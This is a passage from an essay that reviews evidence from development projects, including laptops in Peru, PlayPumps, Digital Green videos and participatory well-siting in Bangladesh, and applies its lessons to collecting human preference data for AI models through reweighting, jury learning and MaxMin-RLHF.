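| Pupils who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
| Pupils who used a computer at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |

Test scores hardly differed. Pupils in the laptop schools scored 0.003 standard deviations higher in maths and language, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.)

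Conditions in the schools did not match the plan, and hardly any schools had internet access. The government would not replace lost or badly damaged laptops, so some head teachers kept them at school, and some parents preferred this because they thought they would have to pay for any damage. Each laptop held about 200 books, far more than most of the children had at home, but the pupils did not read more. The computers' logs showed a lot of word processing, games, music and recording. None of the software was directly linked to the maths or language curriculum.

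Schools did not show clear academic gains even with more time. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) covers 531 other schools from the same original lottery, with records up to 2019. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade exam scores. The share of pupils who moved up to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point, and the programme had no detectable effect on how many finished school or went to university. Comparison schools later received some laptops, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

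Pupils did get better at using these particular laptops. The first trial also found tentative gains in reasoning and verbal fluency, worth about five months of normal progress, but the second group of schools showed no clear improvement in cognitive skills. Teachers in the laptop schools were much more likely to have had training than those in comparison schools, but they were no more skilled with computers. In *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), an earlier version of the study, teachers in comparison schools reported using computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and those in laptop schools reported only 0.8 hours more.

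Both explanations fit. The designers assumed internet access, laptops that went home and teachers who could build lessons around them, and most of these schools had none of these. Toyama would add that weak schools had little for the laptops to amplify, while children who wanted entertainment could use the laptops to get it. The share of pupils who used the laptops for entertainment rose by 14 percentage points.

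A study of school internet access in Peru by Lakdawala and colleagues, which Cueto and colleagues cite, fits the amplification view less well. Scores had risen by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations one year after schools were connected, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. If internet access caused the rise, a better tool helped schools similar to those that laptops had failed to help. But the study compared schools over time instead of assigning connections by lottery, so the rise may have had another cause. The slow growth could also mean that schools had to learn how to use the connection.

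### The PlayPump

The PlayPump is a children's merry-go-round that pumps water from a borehole into a raised tank. Its promoter, quoted in a Stanford Biodesign case study, wanted to spare women the hours they spent collecting water and thought rural African schools needed playground equipment. Selling advertising space on the tank was meant to fund repairs. In 2006 the US government and private foundations announced $16.4 million to install more pumps.

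The plan was to serve up to 10 million people with 4,000 pumps, or 2,500 people per pump. The manufacturer advertised up to 1,400 litres an hour. At that rate, if children turned the wheel day and night, each person would get about 13 litres a day. People involved with the pumps in Mozambique said filling the 2,500-litre tank took about four hours. That is about 625 litres an hour, less than half the advertised rate.

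UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) describes visits to pumps in South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia. When no children were around, adults, mostly women, had to turn the wheel themselves. Some women in South Africa and Mozambique did not mind. Others were embarrassed when passers-by could not tell why they were on a merry-go-round, and all the women interviewed in Zambia disliked it. In one community, adults paid children to turn the wheel.

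At 63% of the Zambian sites, users said that nobody had consulted them properly and that they preferred the handpump the PlayPump had replaced. Three quarters of the tanks carried no advertising, and the same share had no contact details for repairs. One school had waited five months for a tap repair. UNICEF's percentages for Zambia are all rounded eighths, so they may describe as few as eight pumps, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The complaints are still evidence of specific faults in the plan, which a larger sample would not disprove.

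The PlayPump broke down less often than ordinary handpumps, and its main problem was the arrangement for maintaining it. Village water committees had collected fees to maintain the old handpumps. The project transferred responsibility for repairs from these committees to contractors, whom villagers reached through a company in South Africa. Some committees kept collecting fees because nobody had explained that the new system didn't require fees. In Toyama's terms, the project bypassed the local capacity it could have strengthened.

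Each PlayPump installation cost about $14,000, enough for several boreholes with handpumps. UNICEF still thought PlayPumps could be useful in schools, preferably on boreholes that had never had a pump. *The PlayPump* (2010), from Columbia University's Earth Institute, reports that by 2010 even the strongest backers admitted their planned large expansion was unrealistic.

### Cleaner stoves in India

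Smoke from indoor cooking fires damages people's lungs, and improved stoves produce less of it in laboratory tests. *Up in Smoke*, by Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, reports a large randomised trial of one common type in India that followed households for four years. People with the new stoves inhaled less smoke at first, but this benefit had disappeared by the second year. The researchers found no improvement in health at any point, and the stoves did not save fuel.

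The households used the stoves irregularly and often incorrectly, did not maintain them properly, and used them less over time. Hanna and colleagues conclude from this that people placed little value on the stoves. Heeks would call this a gap in objectives, since the designers cared most about smoke and the cooks evidently had other priorities. There was also a gap in resources, because someone in each home had to find the time or money for upkeep.

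An evaluation that ended after the first year would have found only the fall in smoke. Ratings that people give right after reading an AI model's answer can mislead in the same way.

### Farming videos made in the village

Digital Green, the nonprofit behind Farmer.Chat, began as a Microsoft research project on farming videos. The researchers developed it with the GREEN Foundation, a charity whose agents taught farming methods in villages in Karnataka, India. The researchers spent about six months testing different kinds of video in two villages before they settled on a design (Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, *Digital Green*, 2009).

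Farmers found expert lectures monotonous and wanted to see people like themselves, whom they recognised by accent, clothing and manner. A demonstration that used a plastic drum later discouraged some farmers who owned only clay pots. If nobody was present to pause the video and ask questions, audiences often left well before the end.

Even interested farmers often needed help. After one screening about azolla, a water fern that farmers can add to animal feed, 12 of the 16 farmers wanted to grow it. Three managed alone, three asked an agent to check their work, and six needed an agent with them throughout.

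In the final design, the charity's agents filmed local farmers learning a technique. A part-time mediator, who lived in the village and earned up to $30 a month, then showed the videos to small groups three evenings a week and led the discussion. The researchers ran this system in eight villages for 13 months, while eight others had only the agents' usual visits. In the video villages, 85% of farmers adopted at least one new practice, compared with 11% in the others.

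The cost comparison assumes a village of 200 households. The video system cost $630 a year and led to 170 adoptions, or $3.70 per adoption. Ordinary visits cost $840 and led to 22, or $38.18 per adoption. The saving depends on the researchers' estimate that agents spent 80% of their time persuading farmers in ordinary villages but only 20% in video villages. Most of the actual villages had 50 to 80 households, so the real cost per adoption was probably higher in both groups, although the ratio would stay the same.

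The adoption figures may also overstate the videos' effect. Mediators helped record who had adopted a practice, and their pay depended on meeting targets. The charity's agents checked a random sample of the records every week, but a mediator who lived in the village would also notice more adoptions than a visiting agent could. Gandhi and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not measure harvests.

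Later trials found smaller benefits. *Improving Smallholder Agriculture via Video-Based Group Extension* (Baul, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) cites an Ethiopian trial in which Digital Green's approach raised adoption by 3 to 10 percentage points over ordinary visits, compared with 74 points in Karnataka. The paper's own randomised trial added videos to the in-person training that women farmers in Bihar already received. It covered 420 villages, according to J-PAL's *An Evaluation of Digital Green's Agricultural Extension Program in India*. Median rice output rose by 15% per farm and 18% per acre. The average effect was also positive, but a few very large harvests made the estimate too imprecise to be statistically significant.

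The charity, rather than the farmers, decided which practices to promote, although the original project's subtitle includes the phrase "participatory video". Gandhi and colleagues warn against romanticising the farmers' contribution, because most of the expertise came from the agents, and a farmer on screen mainly demonstrated a willingness to learn. A few farmers improved on a technique, and the improvements went into new videos. Farmers had more influence as an audience, because the researchers changed the videos and the screenings when people walked out or complained.

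### Testing the two explanations

Both explanations fit all of these results, which is partly a weakness. After a project fails, a critic can nearly always find a wrong assumption or an institution that was too weak. A better test would be to measure the gap or the local capacity before a project starts and use that measurement to predict the outcome.

A successful project can also begin with a large gap. *Achieving ICT4D Project Success by Altering Context, Not Technology* describes a banking project in Brazil that worked because its users changed the conditions around the technology, whereas the usual methods for closing a gap adapt the technology. The paper argues that some mismatch is inevitable because designers cannot foresee everything about a complex setting. Heeks's explanation still fits this case because the users closed the gap, but a designer who measured the gap at the start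 would have predicted failure.

Designers who cannot foresee every problem need a way to find problems early. Walton and Heeks, in *Can a Process Approach Improve ICT4D Project Success?*, consider replacing top-down management with a process approach, which adjusts the plan as the project goes along. Digital Green did something similar through months of trial and error. The PlayPump's backers, by contrast, committed to thousands of pumps when more than 90% of the existing ones were in South Africa. Countries had to accept at least 100 at a time.

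The Bihar trial provides better evidence for amplification than the failures do. Women in both groups had access to in-person training, so the gain came from adding video to an existing service. In a Ugandan trial of Digital Green's approach, which Baul and colleagues also cite, farmers who received training had 10% higher yields than farmers who received none, but adding recorded voice messages and text reminders made no further difference. Amplification therefore depends on the tool as well as on the human service it supports.

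Toyama's view also implies that people who start with more will gain more. The Kenyan trial of business advice fits this, since the weaker businesses lost income and the stronger ones may have gained. In Bihar, however, the clearest improvements were in the lower half of the range of harvests, and the estimates for the upper half were too imprecise to show whether the most productive farmers gained more. Toyama co-wrote both the Karnataka and Bihar studies, so neither is an independent test of his idea.

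### Top-down and bottom-up designs

Dodson, Sterling and Bennett made the most systematic comparison of design approaches. They reviewed forty articles published between 2003 and 2010 in *Information Technologies & International Development*, which also published the Digital Green study, to find what disappointing projects had in common. They asked whether each project had clear goals, whether it had used data on conditions beforehand, whether outsiders or the community had led it, and whether it had focused on the technology or the people.

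Research on failed projects has concluded that top-down design, a focus on technology and vague goals contributed to poor results. One Laptop per Child and the PlayPump fit this description fairly well, although the PlayPump had a clear goal. But studying only failures can't show how much each feature raises the risk of failure. Suppose 32 of 40 failed projects, or 80%, were top-down. If 80% of all projects were top-down, a top-down project would be no more likely to fail than any other. Measuring the risk requires the same information about successful projects, and journals cover both successes and failures unevenly.

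Projects that pay close attention to users usually also give them a say in the goals. Digital Green's goals came from outside, as in a top-down project, but its designers concentrated on how villagers watched, discussed and tried things. A single case isn't conclusive, but it suggests that close attention to users can achieve a good deal even when they have little formal say.

### Projects that consulted people and still disappointed

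Suzana Brown and Alan Mickelson's 2019 study covers three projects, in Nepal, Rwanda and Peru, whose leaders had worked with local governments and community groups. Each had some success but fell short of its planners' expectations. Brown explains in *Why ICT4D Projects Fail Even With Community Engagement* (ICTworks, 2020) that the planners had consulted part of each community and assumed the rest wanted the same things. For example, a town council may welcome a free internet connection that many residents don't know how to use.

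All three projects also failed to involve the people who carried out the work in designing it, according to the abstract reprinted in Experientia's *Lack of partnership with key community members causes ICT4D projects to fail*. In Peru's laptop programme, those people were the teachers. Digital Green's designers, by contrast, watched the charity's agents at work and fitted the filming into visits the agents already made.

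Brown and Mickelson conclude that falling even slightly short of including everyone in every aspect of a project can cause large problems. This makes their theory hard to disprove, because a critic can always name somebody who was left out. The theory also sets a standard that Digital Green did not meet. Their narrower point, that a planner who has consulted a community needs to know which of its members spoke, is more useful.

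The people who speak up in community consultations are often the most influential. Consultation alone does not prevent elite capture, in which influential members steer a project towards their own interests. *ICT4D Research* (2017), a literature review, argues that studies of failed projects have paid too little attention to imbalances of power, which often produce conflict between groups.

### Technologies that spread through the market

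Mobile phones reached a large share of the world's poor without formally involving them in the design. M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, is another example. The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched it in 2007 after a pilot in which borrowers used it to repay small loans. Participants also used it to send each other money, which showed Safaricom what customers wanted without the need for village meetings, and the company made these transfers the main purpose of the service.

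Market feedback is what a seller learns from the things people buy, keep using or abandon. A company that earns a small fee on every money transfer soon notices when customers stop. The PlayPump's makers lacked this feedback because donors paid for the pumps, so the makers lost no money when a village preferred its old handpump. In Peru the customer was the government, which kept distributing laptops to other schools after the first trial found no gain in test scores.

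But feedback was only one of M-Pesa's advantages. Many Kenyans worked in cities and sent money to relatives in the countryside, so the need existed before the service did, which fits Toyama's view. Safaricom also dominated the market and had a large network of shops that could take in and pay out cash. The phone company Vodacom offered M-Pesa in South Africa too, where more people had bank accounts. Market feedback did not make the service succeed there, but low use led Vodacom to close it in 2016.

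Sellers also learn most from people with money to spend. In Gandhi and colleagues' survey before the Karnataka trial, farmers got new advice mainly from private seed and fertiliser dealers, who were easier to reach than other sources. Some farmers distrusted the dealers because they profited from what they recommended. A dealer has little reason to teach a farmer to make her own compost, even if she would benefit, because he would lose a sale. The subscriptions, usage logs and ratings that guide AI companies similarly miss people who never become customers.

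## Whether local participation causes better results

Case histories such as those of the PlayPump and Digital Green suggest that involving local people helps, but the projects differed in too many ways to tell how much participation contributed. Researchers have tried to isolate its effect, first by comparing many existing projects and later by randomly assigning villages to different ways of making the same decision. Some of the most useful studies concern drinking water, where it is fairly easy to tell whether a project worked.

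### Comparing existing projects

Isham, Narayan and Pritchett (1995), in *Does Participation Improve Performance?*, analysed 121 rural water projects. They concluded that greater participation by a project's intended beneficiaries directly caused better results. Their data were partly subjective, and they answered several objections to using such data.

Isham and colleagues argue that subjective ratings can capture real differences in how much people participated, even if nobody can measure participation precisely. A person who knows that a project succeeded may rate everything about it more highly, including how much people took part, but the researchers found no sign that this halo effect had inflated the ratings much.

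Participation might also be a result of success, since people may join in when a project is already going well. To check for this, Isham and colleagues used case studies, data on the timing of projects, and instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects how much people participate but can't affect the outcome in any other way. If projects' results vary with it, participation must be the reason.

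The method fails if the variable affects the outcome in some other way, and data alone can't fully rule this out. The most likely source of error is the agency in charge. Suppose capable agencies succeed in 80% of their projects and weak ones in 40%, whether or not they consult anyone. Suppose also that each kind runs half of all projects, and that capable agencies consult people in 75% of theirs and weak agencies in 25%. Projects with consultation will then succeed 70% of the time and those without it 50%, even though consultation made no difference.

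### Participation organised from outside

*Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao's review for the World Bank, covers the wider evidence. It distinguishes organic participation, which local activists start themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor organises through a large project. Evidence about one may not apply to the other. Villagers who have organised themselves to demand a well have already shown that they can work together, but a donor who calls a meeting can't assume this of the people who attend. Any effort by an AI company to gather judgments from poor communities would be induced participation.

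Mansuri and Rao argue that communities, which donors often hope will make up for weak governments and markets, have failures of their own. In what they call civil society failures, people who live near each other may be unable to act together even when all of them would benefit. Mansuri and Rao think a good participatory project helps build the ability to act together instead of assuming it exists.

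Their review covers almost 500 studies. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, induced participation works best where the state responds to what communities ask for. Local elites can take control of money that a supportive state doesn't monitor. Results also vary widely between places, so the projects that work well usually have strong ways of learning from mistakes. Civic life tends to change in sudden bursts after long quiet periods, but donors often promise measurable results by a fixed date.

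Mansuri and Rao found that most of the World Bank's own participatory projects paid too little attention to local conditions and did not monitor results well enough to learn from them. In a press release about the review, the World Bank (2012) called for clear incentives for project managers to report failures. Without such incentives, successful projects are more likely than failed ones to be written up, so published cases will make participation look better than it is.

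### The safe-water experiment in Bangladesh

Shallow groundwater in much of Bangladesh contains natural arsenic, which is hard to detect and causes illness only after years of exposure. Safe water often lies 700 to 800 feet down. Few households can afford to drill that far, so neighbours usually have to share a well.

*Community Participation in Decision-Making* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2014) describes an experiment in 126 villages. Between 2008 and 2011, the researchers and the Bangladeshi organisation NGO Forum for Public Health offered each village subsidies and technical advice for up to three safe water sources. Every village had to raise 10 to 20% of the cost within twelve weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each village to one of three ways of deciding where the wells would go.

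In about a third of the villages, staff spent around two days mapping homes and wells with residents and then chose the sites themselves. They favoured areas with many unserved households and used public land where they could.

In another third, staff explained the project and let the village decide however it liked. Some villages held open meetings, some met at the mosque, and in others a few influential people decided behind closed doors.

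In the remaining villages, staff first met men and women, and poor and better-off residents, in separate small groups, and told them that everyone had a right to take part. Staff then required the village to choose its sites unanimously at a meeting that included women and poor residents.

The table shows how far the share of households reporting safe drinking water rose, in percentage points.

| | Staff decided | Village decided freely | Village decided under rules |
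|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 working paper, all villages | 13 | 14 | 22 |
| 2014 working paper, villages where wells were feasible | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| 2021 published version | 14 | 15 | 27 |

Simply handing the decision to the village made almost no difference. Handing it over with rules brought safe water to many more households.

In the abstract of the published version, *How does delegating decisions to communities affect the provision...* (2021), Madajewicz and colleagues report that delegation increased the use of safe water by about 80% compared with decisions by staff, but only when the process limited the influence of elites. This figure looks very different from those in the table because it compares the sizes of two increases, and it isn't the share of households that gained safe water. A rise of 27 points is 80% larger than a rise of 15 and 93% larger than a rise of 14, so "about 80%"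 is approximate. By the same method, the first row of the table gives the rules a 69% advantage over staff decisions.

The rest of the change comes mostly from which villages are included. In 16 villages, rock made it impossible to drill a safe well with local equipment, and the only option was a filter plant that residents considered bulky and unreliable. These villages accepted five of the 32 plants available, and access to safe water did not measurably improve, regardless of who made the decisions. Leaving them out is reasonable, because underground rock has nothing to do with how a village makes decisions. But the case for the rules is weaker with them included, and the advantage reported in the working paper is statistically significant only when they are excluded.

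The experiment had other problems. A project director ignored the random assignment and put every village in one area into the group that received wells. This weakens the comparison between villages with and without the project, but it matters less for the comparison between ways of deciding, because the researchers assigned those at random among the villages that took part. Some data-entry workers also copied and pasted survey answers for whole villages, and termites destroyed some of the paper forms before anyone could re-enter them.

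### Why the rules helped

To keep any family from treating a well as its own, staff put an average of 1.9 water sources per village on public land, compared with 1.3 in villages that made their own choices. But public land is scarce in Bangladeshi villages, so the staff's wells were often a longer walk from people's homes, according to a later draft of *Community Participation in Decision-Making* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2017). Residents knew of more convenient places on private land.

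Villages that decided freely showed clear elite capture. Wells on private land were often privately controlled. An average of five people contributed to the cost in these villages, compared with nine under each of the other processes, and one influential person more often paid for a whole well. Residents who hadn't paid felt uncomfortable using it. These villages got at least as many wells as those where staff decided, but no greater increase in access.

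Villages that decided under the rules also put wells on private land, but they bargained over access first. People at the meetings agreed to a site only if the owner had a reputation for sharing or promised to let others in. Some residents who would not benefit from a new well seem to have traded their consent for the use of an old one. Access rose even among households that didn't use the project's wells, but only in these villages.

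The meetings were similar in size, averaging 34 people under the rules and 29 where staff decided, a difference that could be due to chance. *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?* (Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett, 2023) also reports that only a few people took an active part, most of them high-status men. The rules may therefore have worked mainly by giving everyone else a veto.

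Habib and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a veto can help even if nobody uses it. In an example with invented numbers, one influential family lives at one end of a village and 20 other families live at the other. A safe well is worth 10 to each family that can use it. Walking to the far end takes 3 off that value, and sharing a well on one's own land takes off 1. A selfish influential family will put the well on its own land and keep everyone else out, because it then gains 10 instead of the 7 it would gain by walking to a well at the other end. The village as a whole also gains only 10, while a shared well near the other families would have brought a total of 206.

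Now suppose any family can block the plan, but loses 6 through bad feeling or retaliation if it does. A family that would otherwise get nothing can gain up to 10 by blocking the plan, so its threat is believable and the influential family proposes the shared site from the start. But if the old wells were already fairly safe, a new one might be worth only 4. No family would then accept a loss of 6 to block the plan, so the rules would not change the outcome.

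The results fit this account. The rules doubled the project's effect in Gopalganj compared with the other processes, but made little difference in Matlab. They tended to help most in villages that started with fewer safe wells and where neighbours did less together, and Gopalganj fits that description better than Matlab. In the quarter of villages where the rules had the least effect, the use of safe water barely rose, because the wells were in poor locations or elites had captured them. In the quarter where the rules had the most effect, it rose by 50 percentage points.

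This evidence is weaker than the main result. A difference this large between the regions would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers found it hard to use a village's characteristics to predict how well the rules would work. Success may sometimes depend on whether one resident is willing to stand up to a powerful neighbour, which surveys rarely measure.

### Better attendance in Kenya

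Few other experiments have found such a large benefit. Madajewicz and colleagues compare their results with two experiments from Indonesia. In one, government audits reduced corruption in road building more than monitoring by villagers did. In the other, communities were slightly worse than a central method at identifying households below an official poverty line, partly because they defined poverty differently.

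Sheely (2015), in *Mobilization, Participatory Planning Institutions, and Elite Capture*, tested whether higher attendance gives people more influence. Local governments in Kenya had to hold an annual meeting in each ward, where residents ranked the public projects they wanted. In seven of 14 wards, a waste-management charity that Sheely had helped start encouraged people to attend. Attendance was 82 people in those wards, compared with 42 in the others, and over 30 more people spoke.

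The council's decisions did not come any closer to what residents had asked for. In each group of seven wards, the council funded exactly the two projects residents had ranked highest, in the same order, in only one ward. In four wards, it did not put their top request first.

The council did fund fewer projects in three of the wards with higher attendance. Each of these got only one, whereas every comparison ward got two. Sheely suggests that officials changed their tactics under closer scrutiny, because it is easier to blame a tight budget for a missing project than to defend replacing it with another. This explanation is plausible, but with only three such wards it remains a guess.

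Officials were allowed to change the list for good reasons, such as cost, but they had to explain the changes at a public meeting. When the charity's observers arrived, officials said that too few people had come and that the meeting would take place later. A week later, officials said it had already happened. In Bangladesh, the project would not build a well until everyone at the meeting had agreed on the site, whereas the Kenyan council could ignore the meeting and spend the money anyway.

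An experiment with 14 wards could easily miss a modest improvement. ODI, a think tank that has studied a different planning programme in Kenya, also disputes the general conclusion that participatory planning has little or no effect on governance. Still, Sheely's results are a reason not to measure influence by attendance.

### Costs to participants in Ghana

Participation takes time and money that people could spend on something else. Baldwin, Karlan and colleagues (2022), in *How Political Insiders Lose Out When International Aid Underperforms*, followed 194 villages in Ghana for five years. They randomly chose about half for a programme run by The Hunger Project, an international charity. The programme trained local leaders and helped villagers build a centre with facilities such as a clinic, a bank and a food store. Villagers were expected to contribute money or labour.

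Many people took part, and the new councils had more diverse leaders than the existing institutions. But the researchers found no overall improvement in a combined measure of income, food, health, education and other aspects of well-being. Supporters of the governing party were 0.43 standard deviations worse off in villages that joined the programme.

Baldwin and colleagues think people in participating villages put too much into a project that disappointed them. Households there gave about 10 cedis a year less to other local projects than households in comparison villages, which gave 15 on average. Local governments also funded fewer projects in fields where the charity was active, such as health and water, but more in other fields.

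The loss among government supporters is less certain than the lack of an overall gain, because the estimate comes from about a quarter of the households and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the measures of well-being. The experiment compared the whole programme with no programme, so it can't show whether the same centres would have done better or worse if outsiders had made all the decisions. The Bangladesh experiment is more informative on this point because all its villages received the same offer.

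### Skill and participation in Sierra Leone

Rural chiefs in Sierra Leone often make decisions alone, and many have little schooling. *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of drawing on other people's abilities in 236 villages. Half the villages had been in a participatory programme called GoBifo ("move forward") since 2005. In its first phase, the programme gave each village about $5,000 for local projects and spent months helping residents set up a committee that included women and young men.

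In 2016, local governments ran a competition for building grants of $2,500. Each village nominated five residents with relevant skills, and the nominees and the chief took a written test of reading, arithmetic and project planning. A lottery then determined whether staff publicly encouraged the village to put the highest-scoring nominee or the chief in charge of its application. The village could ignore this advice.

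Villages where staff had recommended the nominee submitted applications that were about 0.4 standard deviations better, and they were 10 percentage points more likely to win a grant. A short management course improved the applications further. GoBifo cost far more but had no detectable effect on the applications. The chiefs could have asked skilled residents for help without prompting, but they often didn't.

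The comparison is a little unfair to GoBifo. An earlier evaluation found that it had improved local facilities and living standards, and most of its direct support had ended by 2012, four years before the competition. A written application also favours people who write well. The experiment shows that a village can gain by letting a skilled person do a technical job, but not that this person knows what the neighbours need. This supports the earlier suggestion that, in AI feedback, experts should judge accuracy and users should judge clarity.

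### Which benefits carry over to AI feedback

The benefit of local information has the closest parallel in AI feedback. Staff in Bangladesh spent two days studying each village and still chose less convenient sites than its residents did. Similarly, a person who reads with difficulty knows things about an answer that a graduate may miss, such as which word made her give up. The Indonesian poverty experiment suggests that people can also judge by a different standard. A developer that checks people's ratings against its own idea of a good answer may mistake a difference in priorities for poor work.

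Unlike a well, which serves one village, an AI model serves many communities. Suppose 90% of farmers in one district prefer an answer that recommends a spray over another answer, because a nearby shop sells the spray cheaply, while 10% prefer it in a district where the spray is hard to find. With equal numbers of annotators from each district, the pooled vote is 50%, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two answers the same reward. Averaging the votes removes the accurate local information that both groups supplied. That information is useful only if the model can tell which district a farmer lives in.

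Annotators also have fewer ways to express what they know. Villagers in Bangladesh could suggest a site or accept one on the condition that the owner shared the water. In the usual comparison task, annotators cannot bargain with each other and choose between answers that somebody else wrote.

The commitment that villagers feel to a well they helped plan mostly has no equivalent in AI. A village that chooses and partly pays for a well has a reason to look after it, and each project well in Bangladesh had a local maintenance committee. An AI model's developer pays for it, maintains and updates it, and can withdraw it, however many local people helped to train it. People might trust a model more if they knew their neighbours had rated its answers, but even in Bangladesh, Madajewicz and colleagues found no evidence that greater acceptance or trust explained the advantage of the rules.

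The number of people involved also makes commitment harder. The median village in the Bangladesh study had 170 households, and about 30 people came to a typical meeting, so most residents probably knew someone who had been there. By contrast, in India, Meta's Community Alignment dataset has roughly one annotator for every 1.2 million people.

Local oversight applies only partly to AI. Villagers can see whether a well exists and whether its owner has locked the gate, but some things are hard to monitor. In the Indonesian road projects, villagers' monitoring reduced the money missing from wages but not from materials. AI users can report a wrong or confusing answer, but they can't see how a developer filtered their ratings or how much weight it gave them. Like the Kenyan council, a developer can invite more people to speak and then do what it had already planned.

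Elite capture has a clear counterpart in AI feedback. Influential people can capture the paid work of rating answers and, through it, the chance to define a good answer. They can't capture the model itself as they could a well, because nobody can fence it off and one person's use of it takes nothing from a neighbour. If an AI company asks a village leader to find annotators, he may choose educated relatives. The village will then count as included in the dataset, although its poorest residents had no say. Some local elites use their education to improve a project for everyone, but even a well-meaning teacher may prefer answers that her less educated neighbours can't follow.

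The rules in Bangladesh limited capture by requiring both representation and unanimity. A developer can easily copy the representation requirement by reserving places for women, poor people and people who read little. But Habib and colleagues' results suggest that reserved places may achieve little unless the people who fill them can block a decision, which annotators in ordinary preference training cannot do. In the earlier pool of 95 literate and five low-literacy annotators, the long text won by a wide margin. Under the Bangladesh rules, those five could have held up the decision until the group found something they could use.

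No developer could let each of several thousand annotators block any answer, since almost every answer would offend or bore someone. A developer could more realistically give a veto to a group, for example by rejecting any style of answer that most low-literacy users cannot understand. The experiments provide no direct evidence on whether this would work. Villagers who used a veto knew what they would gain from it, and the rules seem to have helped most where people badly needed safe water. An annotator who earns an hourly wage may never use the finished model, so she has much less reason to insist on a better answer.

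An annotator may also have less to fear than a villager who opposes a powerful neighbour and has to go on living next to him, because the annotator can disagree in private. This advantage disappears if people don't believe that their answers are private. One Indian health worker, for example, didn't ask a chatbot a question about domestic violence because she thought someone would trace it to her.

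## Reweighting, group-specific rewards and simulated users

If a dataset has only a few judgments from low-literacy users, a developer can give those judgments more influence without recruiting anyone else. The simplest method is to count each judgment several times. More elaborate methods fit a separate reward to each group or user. When a group has supplied no judgments, some researchers use an AI model to simulate its members.

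### Giving scarce judgments more weight

Reweighting multiplies each judgment by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the earlier example about claiming a benefit, literate users prefer the long written explanation 80% of the time and low-literacy users 10%. Suppose the two groups are equally large in the population but supply 950 and 50 of 1,000 judgments. The weights are then

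$$w_{\text{literate}} = \frac{0.50}{0.95} \approx 0.53 \qquad w_{\text{low-literacy}} = \frac{0.50}{0.05} = 10$$

The weighted share preferring the long reply falls from 76.5% to 45%, the same share as in a pool with equal numbers from each group, so the short reply now gets the higher reward.

Reweighting reduces precision, because a weight of 10 also multiplies the effect of every mistake and unusual taste among the 50 judgments. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is about 190 here, so the 1,000 weighted judgments are roughly as informative as 190 from a random sample of the population.

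| Low-literacy judgments out of 1,000 | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

In the last row, the formula divides by zero because the group contributed no judgments. The group fails the overlap condition, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

Even with 50 judgments, all about the same pair of answers, the estimated share of low-literacy users who prefer the long text could easily be off by 8 percentage points in either direction. Getting within 5 points would take about 140 judgments. In a real dataset, the 50 judgments would be spread over many prompts and might come from very few people. If five people supplied them all, each person's judgments would make up a tenth of the weighted total.

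Reweighting also assumes that the few members a developer reached resemble the rest of their group. This is doubtful for people recruited online, who probably read better than the others. Suppose the recruited low-literacy users prefer the long text 30% of the time, while the true figure for the group is 10%. The weighted share for the long text is then 55%, so it wins, although it would have lost with the true figure.

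A developer must also decide whether to give equal weight to each judgment or to each person. According to an online textbook chapter from Stanford, direct preference optimisation implicitly weights people by how much they participate, so heavy users dominate unless the developer corrects for it.

Even weights that match each group's share of the population don't protect a minority's preferences. If low-literacy users make up only 20% of the population, the long text still scores higher, as it did in the representative pool.

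### Choosing a jury

A developer can instead choose the shares deliberately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this for programs that classify online comments as toxic or acceptable. A network learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then allots the seats on an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men, and the program repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines them. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

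Eighteen moderators of online communities tried the system. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors implicit in a large toxicity dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The network's average error in predicting individual jurors' labels was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model.

Jury learning makes the choice of weights visible, and because it models individual annotators, it can represent disagreement within a group. But its jurors come from the existing dataset. If the dataset includes only five low-literacy annotators, a developer who reserves half the seats for such people will draw on the same five every time. If it includes none, the developer can't fill those seats.

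Some developers instead limit the influence of minority judgments. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of image generators, treats these judgments as harmful to training and introduces a method that identifies them partly by how much annotators agree with each other. Many such judgments are probably mistakes, and filtering them out can improve a model. But a low-literacy annotator who correctly reports that she can't follow an answer may be the only person to reject it, so filtering could remove her judgment too.

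### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that one reward cannot fit groups that disagree. In the benefit example, the literate users' votes imply a reward difference of +1.39 between the long and short answers, and the low-literacy users' votes imply −2.20. A single reward model can represent only one difference, such as the +1.18 from the 95:5 pool.

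The researchers prove a lower limit on how much a group loses when a developer tunes a model with a single reward instead of the group's own. Leaving out the constants, it is

$$\text{loss}_u \;\geq\; C \, \epsilon_u \, (1 - \eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the data and $\epsilon_u$ measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. The guaranteed loss is largest for small groups with distinctive preferences.

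In a test with simulated users, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, no better than guessing. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second was 42%.

MaxMin-RLHF avoids the single reward in two stages. The first sorts annotators by their choices, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's schooling or income:

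1. The developer picks a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. It refits each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats the sorting until it settles.

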